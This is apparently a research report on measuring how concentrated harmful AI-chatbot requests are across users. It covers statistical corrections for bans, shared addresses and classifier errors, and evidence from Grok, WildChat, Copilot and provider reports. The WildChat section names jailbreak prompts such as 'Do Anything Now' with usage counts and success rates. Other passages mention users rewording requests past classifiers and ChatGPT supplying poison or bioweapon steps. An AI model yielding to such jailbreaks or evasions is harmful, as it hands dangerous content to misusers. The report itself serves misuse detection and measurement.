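Bans followed by immediate returns distort the tail far more. A person who makes 1,000 harmful requests, with a 1% chance of a ban after each, will go through about 11 accounts with an average of about 90 requests each. A person who makes 100,000 will go through about 1,000 accounts with an average of about 100 each. The counts per account therefore have an exponential tail, however heavy the tail of counts per person is. Only the number of accounts distinguishes the extreme user, and an analyst can't count those accounts without linking them through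 payment details, devices or repeated text.

Shared accounts and internet addresses cause the opposite error, but only if the sharing is uneven. If exactly five people used every account and their counts followed the same negative binomial, the account totals would also follow a negative binomial, with five times the mean and five times the k, so harmful use would look less concentrated across accounts than across people. But most accounts have one user, while a reseller's account or a university's internet address may have thousands. If 50,000 people share an address and each makes an average of 0.02 harmful requests a month, the address will have about 1,000 a month, even if none of them makes more than one or two.

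Counts per address can therefore have a power-law tail even if counts per person do not, simply because the number of people per address has one. Robert and Segers's theorem on insurance claims implies that the tail of counts per address follows the heavier of these two tails, people per address or counts per person. An analyst who has both account names and addresses can repeat the fit for each. If the tail is much heavier by address than by account, sharing is a likely cause, although one person with many accounts would produce the same difference. Checking how many accounts use the busiest addresses, and whether those accounts send similar requests, may help distinguish the two.

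### False positives from heavy ordinary use

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 sounds accurate. But a business that sends 100,000 harmless requests a month will collect about 100 flags, and usually between 80 and 120. If a user makes x harmful requests and n harmless ones, the expected number of flags is

d x + f n

where d is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f is its false-positive rate. Both parts are thinned counts. If the two tails are heavy and large values of x and n rarely occur together, the share of users with at least y flags is approximately

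S(y/d) + S_N(y/f)

where S_N is the survival function of harmless use. Reducing f makes the second term smaller but doesn't change its exponent. If ordinary use has a heavier tail than misuse, false flags will dominate at high enough counts, however good the classifier is.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million users make at least 100,000 harmless requests a month, and that this number falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in requests. With f = 0.1% and perfect detection of harmful requests, the expected numbers of users are:

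| Flags | Real misuse, negative binomial | Real misuse, power law | Harmless heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 137 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 7 | 10 |

If the negative binomial is correct, nearly everyone at the top of the list is innocent. An analyst would find a convincing power law in the flags and might conclude that misuse has a heavy tail, when the heavy tail is actually in ordinary use. The total number of flags is also misleading, because if users average 100 harmless requests a month, the classifier will produce ten million false flags and two million correct ones.

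Ordinary use of chatbots can be very uneven. In the Chai data, half of the conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. These percentages imply an α of about 2.1 over that range. Irvine and colleagues illustrate the tail with a somewhat flatter line, whose α is 1.8. About half of the messages in a conversation come from the chatbot, so a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of chatbot messages would produce two or three false flags in a conversation of 5,000 messages.

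The classifier's errors are often correlated, but the calculation treats them as independent. An application may send the same harmless template 100,000 times, and a classifier that gives identical text an identical score will flag either all of those requests or none. If one template in 1,000 triggers it, the average is still 100 flags per application, but one application in 1,000 has 100,000 flags and the rest have none. Counting each distinct text once would remove this problem. The false-positive rate also depends on what people use the model for. A security researcher or crime novelist might have 5% of their harmless requests flagged, and would then reach 100 flags after only 2,000 such requests.

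Missed harmful requests distort the tail less if the classifier misses the same share for every user, because that is ordinary thinning. But the heaviest users have had the most practice at rewording requests. If the classifier catches a smaller share of their harmful requests, flag counts will have a lighter tail than actual misuse.

Comparing flags with total use is a good first check. At a 0.1% error rate, an account with 100,000 requests would get about 100 flags from errors alone, but 100 flags from 150 requests almost certainly have another cause. For accounts in between, the answer depends on how well the provider knows f. An account with 200 flags from 100,000 requests is ten standard deviations above the prediction, but it would be normal if the error rate for that kind of work were 0.2%. Reviewers can settle such cases by reading 20 or so flagged requests from each of the heaviest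 accounts. In the example, they would read about 2,000 requests for the 100 harmless users with 1,000 or more flags, compared with 12 million if they checked every flag.

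## How much apparent concentration is due to chance?

Suppose that 10,000 harmful requests in a month fall at random on a million users, all with the same underlying rate of 0.01. About 9,950 users make at least one, so about 1% of users account for every harmful request. The top 0.1% account for about 10.5% of the requests, because around 50 of them happen to make two. This concentration is due entirely to chance, so banning all 9,950 users would prevent only about 100 of the next month's 10,000 requests.

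The 1% follows from arithmetic, since 10,000 requests can't come from more than 10,000 people. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues give a real example in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*. Boston averaged fewer than 254 gun incidents a year on 28,530 street units, so less than 1% of the units had to account for all of an average year's incidents, however they arose. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar likewise warn in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* that concentration can be a mechanical result of how much crime a city has.

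### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

A Lorenz curve plots L(p), the share of all requests made by the least active fraction p of users. If everyone made the same number of requests, the curve would be the diagonal L(p) = p. The more unequal the users are, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The top fraction q of users make 1 − L(1 − q) of the requests, so each top share can be calculated from one point on the curve.

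The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 if all users are equal and close to 1 if one user in a large population makes every request. It also equals

G = (average of |X₁ − X₂|) / 2m

where X₁ and X₂ are the counts of two users picked at random and m is the mean count.

In the two invented populations at the beginning of this report, the Gini coefficient is 0.52 for A and 0.94 for B. But everyone in A has the same rate, so the 0.52 is entirely due to chance. In the million-user example the coefficient is 0.99, higher than in B, although the users are again identical.

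Last month's counts show who made the requests, but how much users really differ depends on their underlying rates, which also predict next month's requests if they are stable. Mohler and colleagues therefore argue that concentration should mean the concentration of rates. Over a long enough period, the concentration of counts matches that of rates, because each user's count divided by the time approaches that user's rate, but this can take a lot of data. In their simulation of 1,000 places, the busiest 5% had 22% of the total underlying crime rate. The share calculated from raw counts started near 100% and fell to 22% only after several thousand crimes.

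### Two corrections from criminology

Mohler and colleagues' correction estimates the distribution of rates and measures its concentration:

1. Fit a negative binomial to the counts, including the zeros, to estimate k.
2. Take the gamma distribution with that k as the distribution of users' rates.
3. Calculate the Lorenz curve and Gini coefficient of the gamma distribution.

The result is the Poisson-gamma concentration. It depends only on k, because changing the mean multiplies everyone's rate by the same factor. *Expectations of some ratio-type estimators under the gamma distribution* (2025) gives the formula for the Gini coefficient:

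G = Γ(k + ½) / [√π Γ(k + 1)]

This is 0.5 when k = 1, 0.88 when k = 0.1 and 0.999 when k = 0.001, the value in the example with 100 million users.

Mohler and colleagues applied the method to 8,911 homicides in Chicago from 2001 to 2017, on a grid of 6,524 squares. In a single year, the busiest squares had about 35% of homicides by the raw count but 15% by the corrected estimate, which was also the estimate from all 17 years together. (The paper calls these squares the top 5%, but its numbers fit only the top 100 squares, or 1.5%. With about 520 homicides a year, the busiest 5% would have at least 62%.)

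The other correction, the rare event concentration coefficient (RECC), does not assume a gamma distribution. Prieto Curiel and Bishop (2016), in *A measure of the concentration of rare events*, divide the population into a few groups, each with its own Poisson rate. Software estimates the number of groups, their rates λᵢ and their shares of the population qᵢ. The coefficient is the Gini coefficient of those rates:

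RECC = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ qⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ| / (2 Σᵢ qᵢ λᵢ)

If one group is enough, RECC is 0. If there are two groups and one has a rate of zero, RECC is that group's share of the population.

### A worked example

Prieto Curiel and Bishop used a 1993 survey of burglaries in the Netherlands. Of 39,849 households, 36,632 had no burglaries, 2,548 had one and 669 had more, and there were about 4,275 burglaries in total. Their model divided the households into five risk groups, with 58.2% in a group with no risk and 12 households in the highest-risk group, which averaged 7.93 burglaries a year. A negative binomial fitted to the same counts has k = 0.18.

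| | Gini coefficient | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed burglaries | 0.936 | 28% |
| Burglaries expected if all households had equal rates | 0.903 | 15% |
| Underlying rates, Poisson-gamma | 0.815 | 16% |
| Underlying rates, five groups (RECC) | 0.764 | 18% |

The raw Gini coefficient of 0.936 is only slightly above the 0.903 that chance alone would produce if every household had the same burglary rate. But the rates did differ, since equal rates would have produced about 214 households with two or more burglaries, a third of the actual number.

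The five-group model has a lower Gini coefficient but a higher top share. The Gini coefficient compares every household with every other, so it depends heavily on how a model divides the many households with few or no burglaries. The top share is more useful to a provider interested in extreme users. The Poisson-gamma figure of 16% may be too low, because the fitted negative binomial predicts about seven households with six or more burglaries and the survey found 17.

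If each household's burglary rate had stayed the same, the 1% of households with the most burglaries in 1993 would have had about 11% of the next year's burglaries under the Poisson-gamma model, or 14% under the five-group model. Both shares are well below 28%, and also below the share expected for the 1% of households with the highest underlying rates, because some households with high rates were lucky in 1993 and some with low rates were unlucky.

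### How well do the corrections work?

*Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* (Prieto Curiel, 2019) tested measures of concentration on 10,000 simulated populations in which everyone had the same crime rate, so a good measure should have shown no concentration. The raw Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% both rose steeply as crime became rarer. RECC stayed close to zero throughout. The Poisson-gamma concentration did well at higher rates but became unstable at low ones.

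In the million-user example, nearly all the information about k comes from the roughly 50 users with two requests. Chance alone would produce 60 or more such users about 9% of the time, and a count of 60 would give an estimated k of about 5 and a Gini coefficient of 0.25 instead of 0.

This test favours RECC, though, because equal rates are exactly its one-group case, while the gamma distribution approaches equal rates only as k goes to infinity. Mohler and colleagues compared the methods on random samples of the Chicago homicides, using the raw share in the full data as the true value. With 100 homicides, the average error was 585% for the raw share, 108% for RECC and 38% for the Poisson-gamma model. With 400, the errors were 139%, 8% and 11%. Either correction is much better than none, and an analyst can choose between them by AIC.

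RECC is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. Removing the 17 Dutch households with six or more burglaries from the data would lower RECC by 0.055, compared with 0.001 for the raw Gini coefficient. Prieto Curiel and Bishop consider this sensitivity an advantage because the index can detect a change among the most burgled households. But chance differences in a handful of households can change it too.

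Both corrections assume that one event does not trigger another. Mohler and colleagues simulated places where each crime quickly triggered an average of 0.7 more. The busiest 5% of places accounted for 22% of the total background rate, but after 2,500 crimes the Poisson-gamma estimate was 52%, hardly better than the raw 57%. Removing the crimes that others had probably triggered lowered the estimate to 29%. A user who retries a refused request ten times creates the same problem, so a provider should try counting sessions of misuse as well as single requests.

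### Leaving out users with no harmful requests

If a fraction h of users have at least one harmful request, and G₊ is the Gini coefficient among those users alone, the coefficient for everyone is

G = 1 − h + hG₊

In the Dutch data, the share of households with no burglaries (1 − h) is 0.919, which accounts for nearly all of the coefficient of 0.936. Among burgled households alone, the coefficient is 0.21. In the million-user example, leaving out users with a count of zero reduces the coefficient from 0.99 to 0.005.

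Dropping the zeros hides real inequality when requests are rare, because almost everyone who makes any requests makes exactly one, whatever the underlying rates. The second figure is closer to the true value only because the users in that example really are equal. If their rates followed a gamma distribution with k = 1, which has a true Gini coefficient of 0.5, the figure would be only about 0.01. Prieto Curiel compares dropping the zeros to declaring South Africa equal after looking only at its richest 10%. A modified Gini coefficient that some criminologists use, which limits the number of people to the number of crimes, fails in the same way.

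The choice also reverses the effect of a longer observation period. Marketing researchers usually measure concentration among people who bought a product at least once. Schmittlein, Cooper and Morrison (1993) warned in *Truth in Concentration in the Land of (80/20) Laws* that figures such as "20% of customers make 80% of purchases" are much easier to calculate than to interpret. Sharp, Romaniuk and Graham (2019) described 22 European grocery categories in *Marketing's 60/20 Pareto Law*. The top 20% of a brand's buyers typically made 40% of purchases over a quarter, 50% over a year and 60% over five years. A longer period adds many very light buyers, which raises the top 20%'s share of purchases.

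If everyone is included, a longer period makes purchases or requests look less concentrated. The table shows this for users who average 0.1 harmful requests a month, with k = 1:

| Period | Top 20% of all users | Top 20% of users with any requests |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 100% | 27% |
| One year | 63% | 44% |
| Ten years | 54% | 51% |

Both columns approach 52%, the share for the underlying rates, but neither the monthly nor the yearly figures are close to it. Two providers with identical users could report 100% and 27% for the same month. Kim (2012), in *An analysis of the concentration of consumer purchasing in FMCG markets*, reached a similar conclusion for groceries and household goods. If purchases follow a negative binomial distribution, the top-20% share changes systematically with the proportion of households that buy and how much they buy on average.

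Sharp and colleagues also report that half of one year's heavy buyers are not in the top 20% the next year, even for brands with stable sales. Some of these buyers will have changed their habits, but many would have dropped out of the top 20% by chance alone.

### Bias in the Gini coefficient itself

A separate problem arises when an analyst estimates the Gini coefficient from a sample of n users. The usual formula is

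Ĝ = Σ |Xᵢ − Xⱼ| / [(n − 1) Σ Xᵢ]

where the first sum covers every pair of users. For a gamma distribution, the average of Ĝ over many samples equals the true value at any sample size. In 2025, Vila and Saulo showed in three papers that this is not true of several related distributions.

*On the bias of the Gini estimator* covers Poisson and geometric counts (geometric counts are negative binomial with k = 1). When requests are rare, Gini estimates from small samples are too low on average. With a Poisson rate of 0.01 and 100 users, the paper's formula gives an average estimate of 0.63 when the true value is 0.99. This is mainly because 37% of such samples contain no requests, and the paper sets Ĝ to zero for those. With 10,000 users, the bias is about 0.0001.

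*On the bias of the Gini coefficient estimator for zero-truncated Poisson distributions* covers data without zeros. In simulations with 5 to 50 people, the Gini estimate was most biased for small samples and low rates. Vila and Saulo estimate this bias and subtract it, which brings the average estimate closer to the true value but hardly changes the typical size of the error.

*Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* simulated samples of 10 to 16 from two groups with different gamma distributions. The Gini estimates were too high on average, and the bias grew as the groups differed more.

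These biases should rarely matter to a provider with thousands of users. More importantly, correcting them improves the estimate of the Gini coefficient of the counts, not of the rates. In the million-user example, the corrected figure would still be 0.99.

### Top shares under a power law

With a heavy tail, chance can also make harmful use look less concentrated than it is. If counts follow a continuous power law from some minimum upwards, the top fraction q of users account for

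q^((a − 1)/a)

of the total. The top 1% have 10% when a = 2, 22% when a = 1.5 and 66% when a = 1.1, which is about the value in the 100-million-user example.

When a is close to 1, a sample usually shows a smaller share than this. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples of different sizes with a = 1.1:

| Sample size | Average share of top 1% | Standard deviation |
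|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 16 points |
| 100,000 | 54% | 9 points |
| 1 million | 58% | 9 points |
| 100 million | 61% | 5 points |

Even with 100 million observations, the estimated share averages five percentage points below the true 66%, because most samples miss the most extreme users. When a sample includes one, the share can be much higher. In population B, the top 1% made 55% of the requests, but without the single heaviest user they would have made 43%.

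A growing service could therefore report rising concentration even if its users' behaviour had not changed. Splitting the data lowers the measured concentration. If a provider divided a million such users into ten equal regions, the top 1% would have an average share of 54% within regions, compared with 58% overall.

Taleb and Douady recommend first estimating a and then calculating the share from the formula. This removes the dependence on sample size, but a small error in a can change the calculated share substantially. The formula gives 80% for a = 1.05 and 46% for a = 1.2. It also allows for users with more requests than any rate limit would permit, so the share on a real service may be lower.

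A provider with complete logs doesn't need the formula to describe last month, because the observed share is exact. To compare two services or two months, it should sample the same number of users at random from each. If the average counts also differ, it can delete requests at random from the sample with the higher average until the averages match. Neither the number of users nor the average count can then explain any remaining difference in the top share.

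## What do existing chatbot logs show about concentration?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of power-law, negative binomial and lognormal fits to per-user counts of harmful requests to an AI model. Researchers have published some per-user counts without fitting a distribution to them, and have fitted distributions to other features of chatbot logs.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) comes closest in method. It measured the complexity of logged conversations, including jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). For each of 36 combinations of measure and conversation type, it compared a power law with an exponential and a lognormal. It counted a combination as a power law only if both comparisons gave a p-value above 0.05, which normally means that the data can't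 separate the models. None of the 36 met this criterion, which shows only that at least one comparison was decisive for each combination, not which model fit better. The complexity of a conversation is also weak evidence of how many conversations a user has.

### A rough test on the Grok counts

Fontana and colleagues counted the confirmed cases of sexualised images that each user obtained from Grok, which is the closest data to what this question needs. They did not fit a distribution, but their published totals allow a rough comparison of the models. Each model in the table matches the average number of cases per user and the number of users with none, and the rows show its predictions for the remaining users.

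| | Observed | Negative binomial | Poisson-lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with exactly one case | 669 | 506 | 620 | 640 |
| Users with two or more | 170 | 333 | 220 | 200 |
| Cases from the nine most active users | 309 | 85 | 240 | 290 |

The negative binomial, with k = 0.04, fits the data badly. It predicts twice as many repeat users as there were, and far too few cases among the most active users. The nine most active users averaged 34.3 cases, so at least one had 35 or more. Under this model, the chance that anyone in the sample would reach 35 is about one in 40,000.

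The Poisson-lognormal (σ = 2.3) and the power law (α = 2.56) both come fairly close, though they predict slightly too few users with a single case. The published totals aren't enough to tell which fits better. A full table of how many users had two, three, four or more cases would allow a proper fit, but with only 170 repeat users, that might well be inconclusive too.

A thinned negative binomial is still a negative binomial, so this failure would also count against it for the complete record if Fontana and colleagues had recorded conversations independently of one another. Their sampling wasn't quite independent, because ten accounts visited Grok's public replies page at random times and each visit returned about 20 of the most recent conversations. If one user sent several requests within a minute, a visit could catch all of them or none, which would make the tail look heavier. The fraction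 of all conversations caught is also unknown, so these counts can't be converted into full ones.

The labels are better than in most logs because a person checked them. An open-source model flagged 2,643 conversations, and the reviewer confirmed 1,526. Without the review, 42% of the cases would have been false, and many of those could have belonged to a few heavy users of innocent image editing. But the images from another 1,436 conversations, nearly as many as the confirmed cases, had disappeared before the model could examine them, perhaps because users deleted them or X took them down. If X had removed mainly the images of its worst users, the observed tail would be too light.

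The sample also dates from after January 2026, when X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers and restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The counts therefore cover the people who continued under those rules, and the tail may have been different before.

### WildChat and its labels

The most widely used public log is WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users needed no account, but had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

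The dataset replaces each IP address with a hash, a code that is the same every time that address appears, so researchers can link conversations from one address without knowing what it is. But addresses identify people poorly, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some changed in the middle of a conversation. The details that a browser sends about itself rarely changed, so combining them with the address might link a person's conversations more reliably.

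Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of user messages, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most of the flags were correct, so either classifier alone misses many messages that the other correctly flags.

In WildChat, 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. All other categories, such as violence and hate, account for about 18,000 messages, so a count of toxic messages per IP address is mostly a count of sexual messages. It could be a good test of the statistical methods, but it would be a poor guide to how concentrated requests for malware or weapons are.

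Zhao and colleagues also counted seven jailbreak prompts that people had copied from the internet. They give the number of uses and users (that is, addresses) for each, and the share of replies that at least one classifier flagged, which they treat as the success rate:

| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
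| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Chance can't explain these numbers. If the 2,337 uses of Do Anything Now had been spread at random across all the addresses in WildChat, about 2,324 addresses would have used it, but only 531 did. The table doesn't show the shape of the tail, though, because it gives only a total and a number of users for each prompt, and all three models can match any such pair. For example, the heaviest user of Narotica could have used it 19 times or 3,693 times.

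The two prompts that worked least often also had the fewest uses per user. This fits the earlier idea that success encourages people to try again, but it may also be that people who want erotica want a lot of it. Seven prompts are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The raw conversations are public, so anyone could count toxic messages per address and fit the three models. A newer collection, *ShareChat* (2025), reports toxicity by message and by conversation, so it also doesn't show how toxicity is spread across users.

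### Two percent of users, 80% of the fiction

The best published concentration figure from WildChat is for fiction requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to label 573,453 English conversations from the first release and found that 195,271 of them (34%) asked for fiction. Within that subset, 2% of users were responsible for more than 80% of the conversations. When the researchers allowed only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%, so only a minority of users were interested in it.

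Fiction isn't harmful in itself, but the fiction subset contains 67,744 (71%) of the 94,870 English conversations labelled toxic in WildChat. It also contains 90% of those that Gupta and colleagues' model labelled sexually explicit. The toxic conversations are therefore probably concentrated among few users too, although not necessarily the same 2%.

To account for people who used several addresses, Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state or region if they had sent nearly identical prompts. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. They don't specify which conversations these figures cover, but the fiction subset is by far the most likely. All of WildChat has 204,736 addresses and about half of its conversations are in English, so 12,947 is far too few for all the English ones. They also report in a footnote that 4,413 estimated users had at least two fiction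 conversations, which is a plausible share of 10,082.

If that is right, the average user in the subset had 19.4 fiction conversations. The top 2%, about 200 people, averaged more than 770 each, and everyone else averaged fewer than four. Under a negative binomial with the same average, the top 2% would have at most about 21% of the conversations, however small k is. Under a power law with a tail exponent a of about 1.06, or a sufficiently wide lognormal, they would have 80%. As with Grok, the negative binomial doesn't fit, and the published figures aren't enough to choose between the power law and the lognormal.

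If the merging missed some of a person's addresses, true concentration is higher than 80%. But Gupta and colleagues also warn that it can wrongly merge people who used the same template, which would overstate concentration by counting several people as one heavy user.

Much of the heavy use was repetition. Over several months, the most prolific user started thousands of conversations with the same or nearly the same scene, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* unexpectedly goes into labour. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of opening prompts were exact or near repeats of an earlier one. The average was 69% for the heaviest 2% of these users and 85% for the ten most prolific.

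Counting each distinct prompt only once would reduce a typical top-ten user's count by 85% and an average user's by 42%, so the ratio between the two would shrink to about a quarter of its former size. A provider that wants to know how often people try to obtain something harmful may prefer to count distinct prompts, while one that worries about the volume of harmful output should count every conversation.

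### What happens when researchers remove the heaviest addresses

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied how people's use of chatbots changes over time, using a later and larger release called WildChat-4.8M. They worried that some addresses belonged to shared networks, such as those of companies or universities. They therefore removed every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and every address with more than 161 conversations. (They chose 161 because it was the largest count that at least ten addresses had.)

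This removed 3,099 addresses with 677,000 conversations, which is 0.17% of the addresses but about 21% of the conversations. The removed addresses averaged 218 conversations each, and the remaining 1.8 million averaged 1.4.

Excluding users with more than 161 conversations is a sensible precaution when studying typical users, but it removes the heavy users that a study of the tail needs. The heaviest fiction users averaged more than 770 conversations, so the rule would probably delete most of them. Their repetitive prompts suggest that each is one person, or perhaps a script, rather than many students sharing a connection.

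In the example with 100 million users, suppose that the power law with α = 2.10 is correct and an analyst applies such a cutoff, deleting everyone with more than 161 harmful requests. This removes about 650 of the 304,000 users with any harmful requests and, in the long run, more than half of the requests. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the remaining users gives an α of about 2.29 with a threshold of 10, and about 3.15 with a threshold of 50. The analyst would see the tail steepen and might well conclude that it was exponential, although the deletion alone caused the steepening.

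The fit can allow for the cutoff by dividing each probability by the model's probability of a count of 161 or less. This removes the bias, but the cleaned data still contain no evidence about counts above 161. The correction also works only for a cutoff that depends on the count. The limits on countries and languages remove heavy users too, because someone with 500 conversations has had more opportunities to travel or try another language than someone with two. No simple formula describes how many heavy users these limits remove.

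Keeping every address also creates a problem, because a real shared network can look like an extreme user. An analyst could fit the data with and without the suspicious addresses and publish both results. Reading a sample of conversations from each of the largest addresses would also help, since there are only 3,099 of them here.

Harmful requests in WildChat-4.8M are also hard to count because much of the dataset comes from software rather than people typing. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations began with a template, which they defined as the same first 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations. One template, for a chatbot named Zexy in a gaming group, accounts for 200,698 conversations. An application like this may pass on messages from thousands of people. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of this traffic by using only conversations from before September 2024.

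Sexual content also seems to be largely missing. The starting dataset had about 3.2 million conversations, despite its name. Adult content made up 0.3% to 0.7% of conversations, depending on how active the users were, whereas Gupta and colleagues labelled 10% of the English conversations in the first release as explicit. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Anyone fitting a tail to toxic conversations should first check that their version still includes them.

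### Ordinary use of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where account logins and cookies identify users much more reliably. They report that the number of days on which a Copilot user was active follows a power law with an exponential cutoff. This per-user count measures ordinary use. It also can't exceed the 183 days of the study, so its tail had to fall below a power law at some point, however users behaved.

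Heavy Copilot users differed from light ones from their first conversations, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes over a user's own history. For ordinary use, this favours stable differences between people over the theory that everyone starts alike and some escalate. Harmful use could work differently, for example if people learn which jailbreaks succeed, but a provider could easily repeat the analysis on harmful requests in its own logs.

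The comparison also gives a reason not to apply WildChat's concentration figures to other services. WildChat users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active users more than its least active ones in the tasks and subjects of their conversations. WildChat's chatbot was free, required no login and was hosted on a site for programmers, so it probably attracted unusually heavy users. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it may also have attracted people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public log.

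### OpenAI's check against private data

OpenAI has tested WildChat against its own private logs, though for a different purpose. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat to predict how often a new model misbehaves. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, deleted the last reply in each, and had five recent OpenAI models write new ones. Another model then judged the replies for 19 kinds of problem, including disallowed sexual or violent content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with those from at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

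The predictions were more accurate than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. The problems' frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude, and the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, with 95% within a factor of about 11. They were much less accurate for problems that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks.

This is good evidence that WildChat can be used to predict rates of model misbehaviour per conversation, but it isn't evidence about how misuse is distributed over users. Populations with the same average rate can have very different tails, so WildChat could pass OpenAI's test and still have a far heavier or lighter tail than ChatGPT.

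Heavy users also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Fiction about *Doki Doki Literature Club!* makes up about 2% of all WildChat conversations, so a random sample of 100,000 would include about 2,150, many from the same person. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a problem with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Their calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, but thousands of near-identical ones are not.

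OpenAI could run the missing check with data it already has by choosing one type of harmful request, counting those requests per user in both logs, and publishing the counts in a table. The logs identify users differently, which would complicate the comparison, but even a rough match would make WildChat much more useful for studying concentration.

### Cases that providers choose to publish

Providers' reports cover more serious misuse than WildChat does, but they include only selected accounts. Anthropic's study of malicious cyber activity, described earlier, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that these were a subset of the accounts banned in that period. Anthropic chose them because it had enough detail about their activities to match them to a standard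 catalogue of hacking techniques.

An account that made one malicious request and then stopped would rarely leave that much detail, so light users are probably scarce in the sample. Users with no malicious requests are absent. The 832 accounts can't be used to calculate what share of harmful cyber requests comes from the top 1% of users, because neither the total number of requests nor the number of users is known.

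Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* gives a total of 13,873 recorded actions for these accounts, or about 17 each. An action here is a type of behaviour that Anthropic identified, and one action might take a single request or hundreds, so 17 is not an average of X. A table of actions per account would show how varied the attacks were, but to learn anything about the tail of X, we would need Anthropic to publish requests per account, preferably for all its cyber bans and not only the well-documented ones.

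Anthropic's September 2026 case studies are even more selective. They cover activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from scams and influence operations to biological misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic says the cases aren't typical misuse, so a tail fitted to their pooled counts would describe the company's choice of cases rather than any real population of users.

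Press reports usually give even less information. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some received step-by-step instructions that, according to OpenAI employees, a high-school biology student could follow.

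This figure is a count of users and doesn't include how many requests each one made. If OpenAI found all of them, dividing by the total number of ChatGPT users would give S(1), the first point on the survival function, but the rest of the curve would still be unknown. The figure would be the same if hundreds of people each asked once or if a few dozen of them asked repeatedly. OpenAI also suspended the accounts involved, which would have cut their request counts short.

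## How can the tail be estimated from incomplete logs, and how far can it be extrapolated?

An analyst can correct for an incomplete log by modelling both users' true counts, for example with a power law, and how those counts become records. Combining the two parts in a single likelihood lets the analyst fit the distribution of true counts directly, instead of fitting the recorded counts and adjusting the result afterwards.

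### One likelihood for users and records

Let R(y | x) be the probability that a user who made x harmful requests has y of them on record. Across all users,

P(Y = y) = Σ P(X = x) × R(y | x)

If the provider records each request with probability p, R is the binomial formula for thinning. Classifier errors change it. Suppose that the classifier catches a share d of the recorded harmful requests and wrongly flags a share f of the recorded harmless ones. For a user with n harmless requests, Y is then the number of flags, and

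R(y | x, n) = Σ Binomial(j; x, pd) × Poisson(y − j; pfn)

where j is the number of correct flags and the sum runs from 0 to y.

If the provider has a fixed chance of banning a user after each flag, a user banned at y flags contributes S_Y(y), the probability of y or more flags, as in the earlier correction for bans. The log-likelihood is

ℓ = N₀ ln P(Y = 0) + Σ ln P(Y = yᵢ) + Σ ln S_Y(yⱼ)

Here N₀ is the number of users with no flags, the first sum covers flagged users who kept their accounts, and the second covers banned users. If N₀ is unknown, the analyst drops the first term and subtracts ln[1 − P(Y = 0)] for each user in the log to correct for zero truncation. The analyst then finds the parameters that maximize ℓ numerically.

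In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) used the same structure for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil, with a Poisson model for true cases and a binomial model for reported cases. They preferred this to treating every incomplete count as a lower bound, because lower bounds give no information about how much is missing.

### What the log alone cannot show

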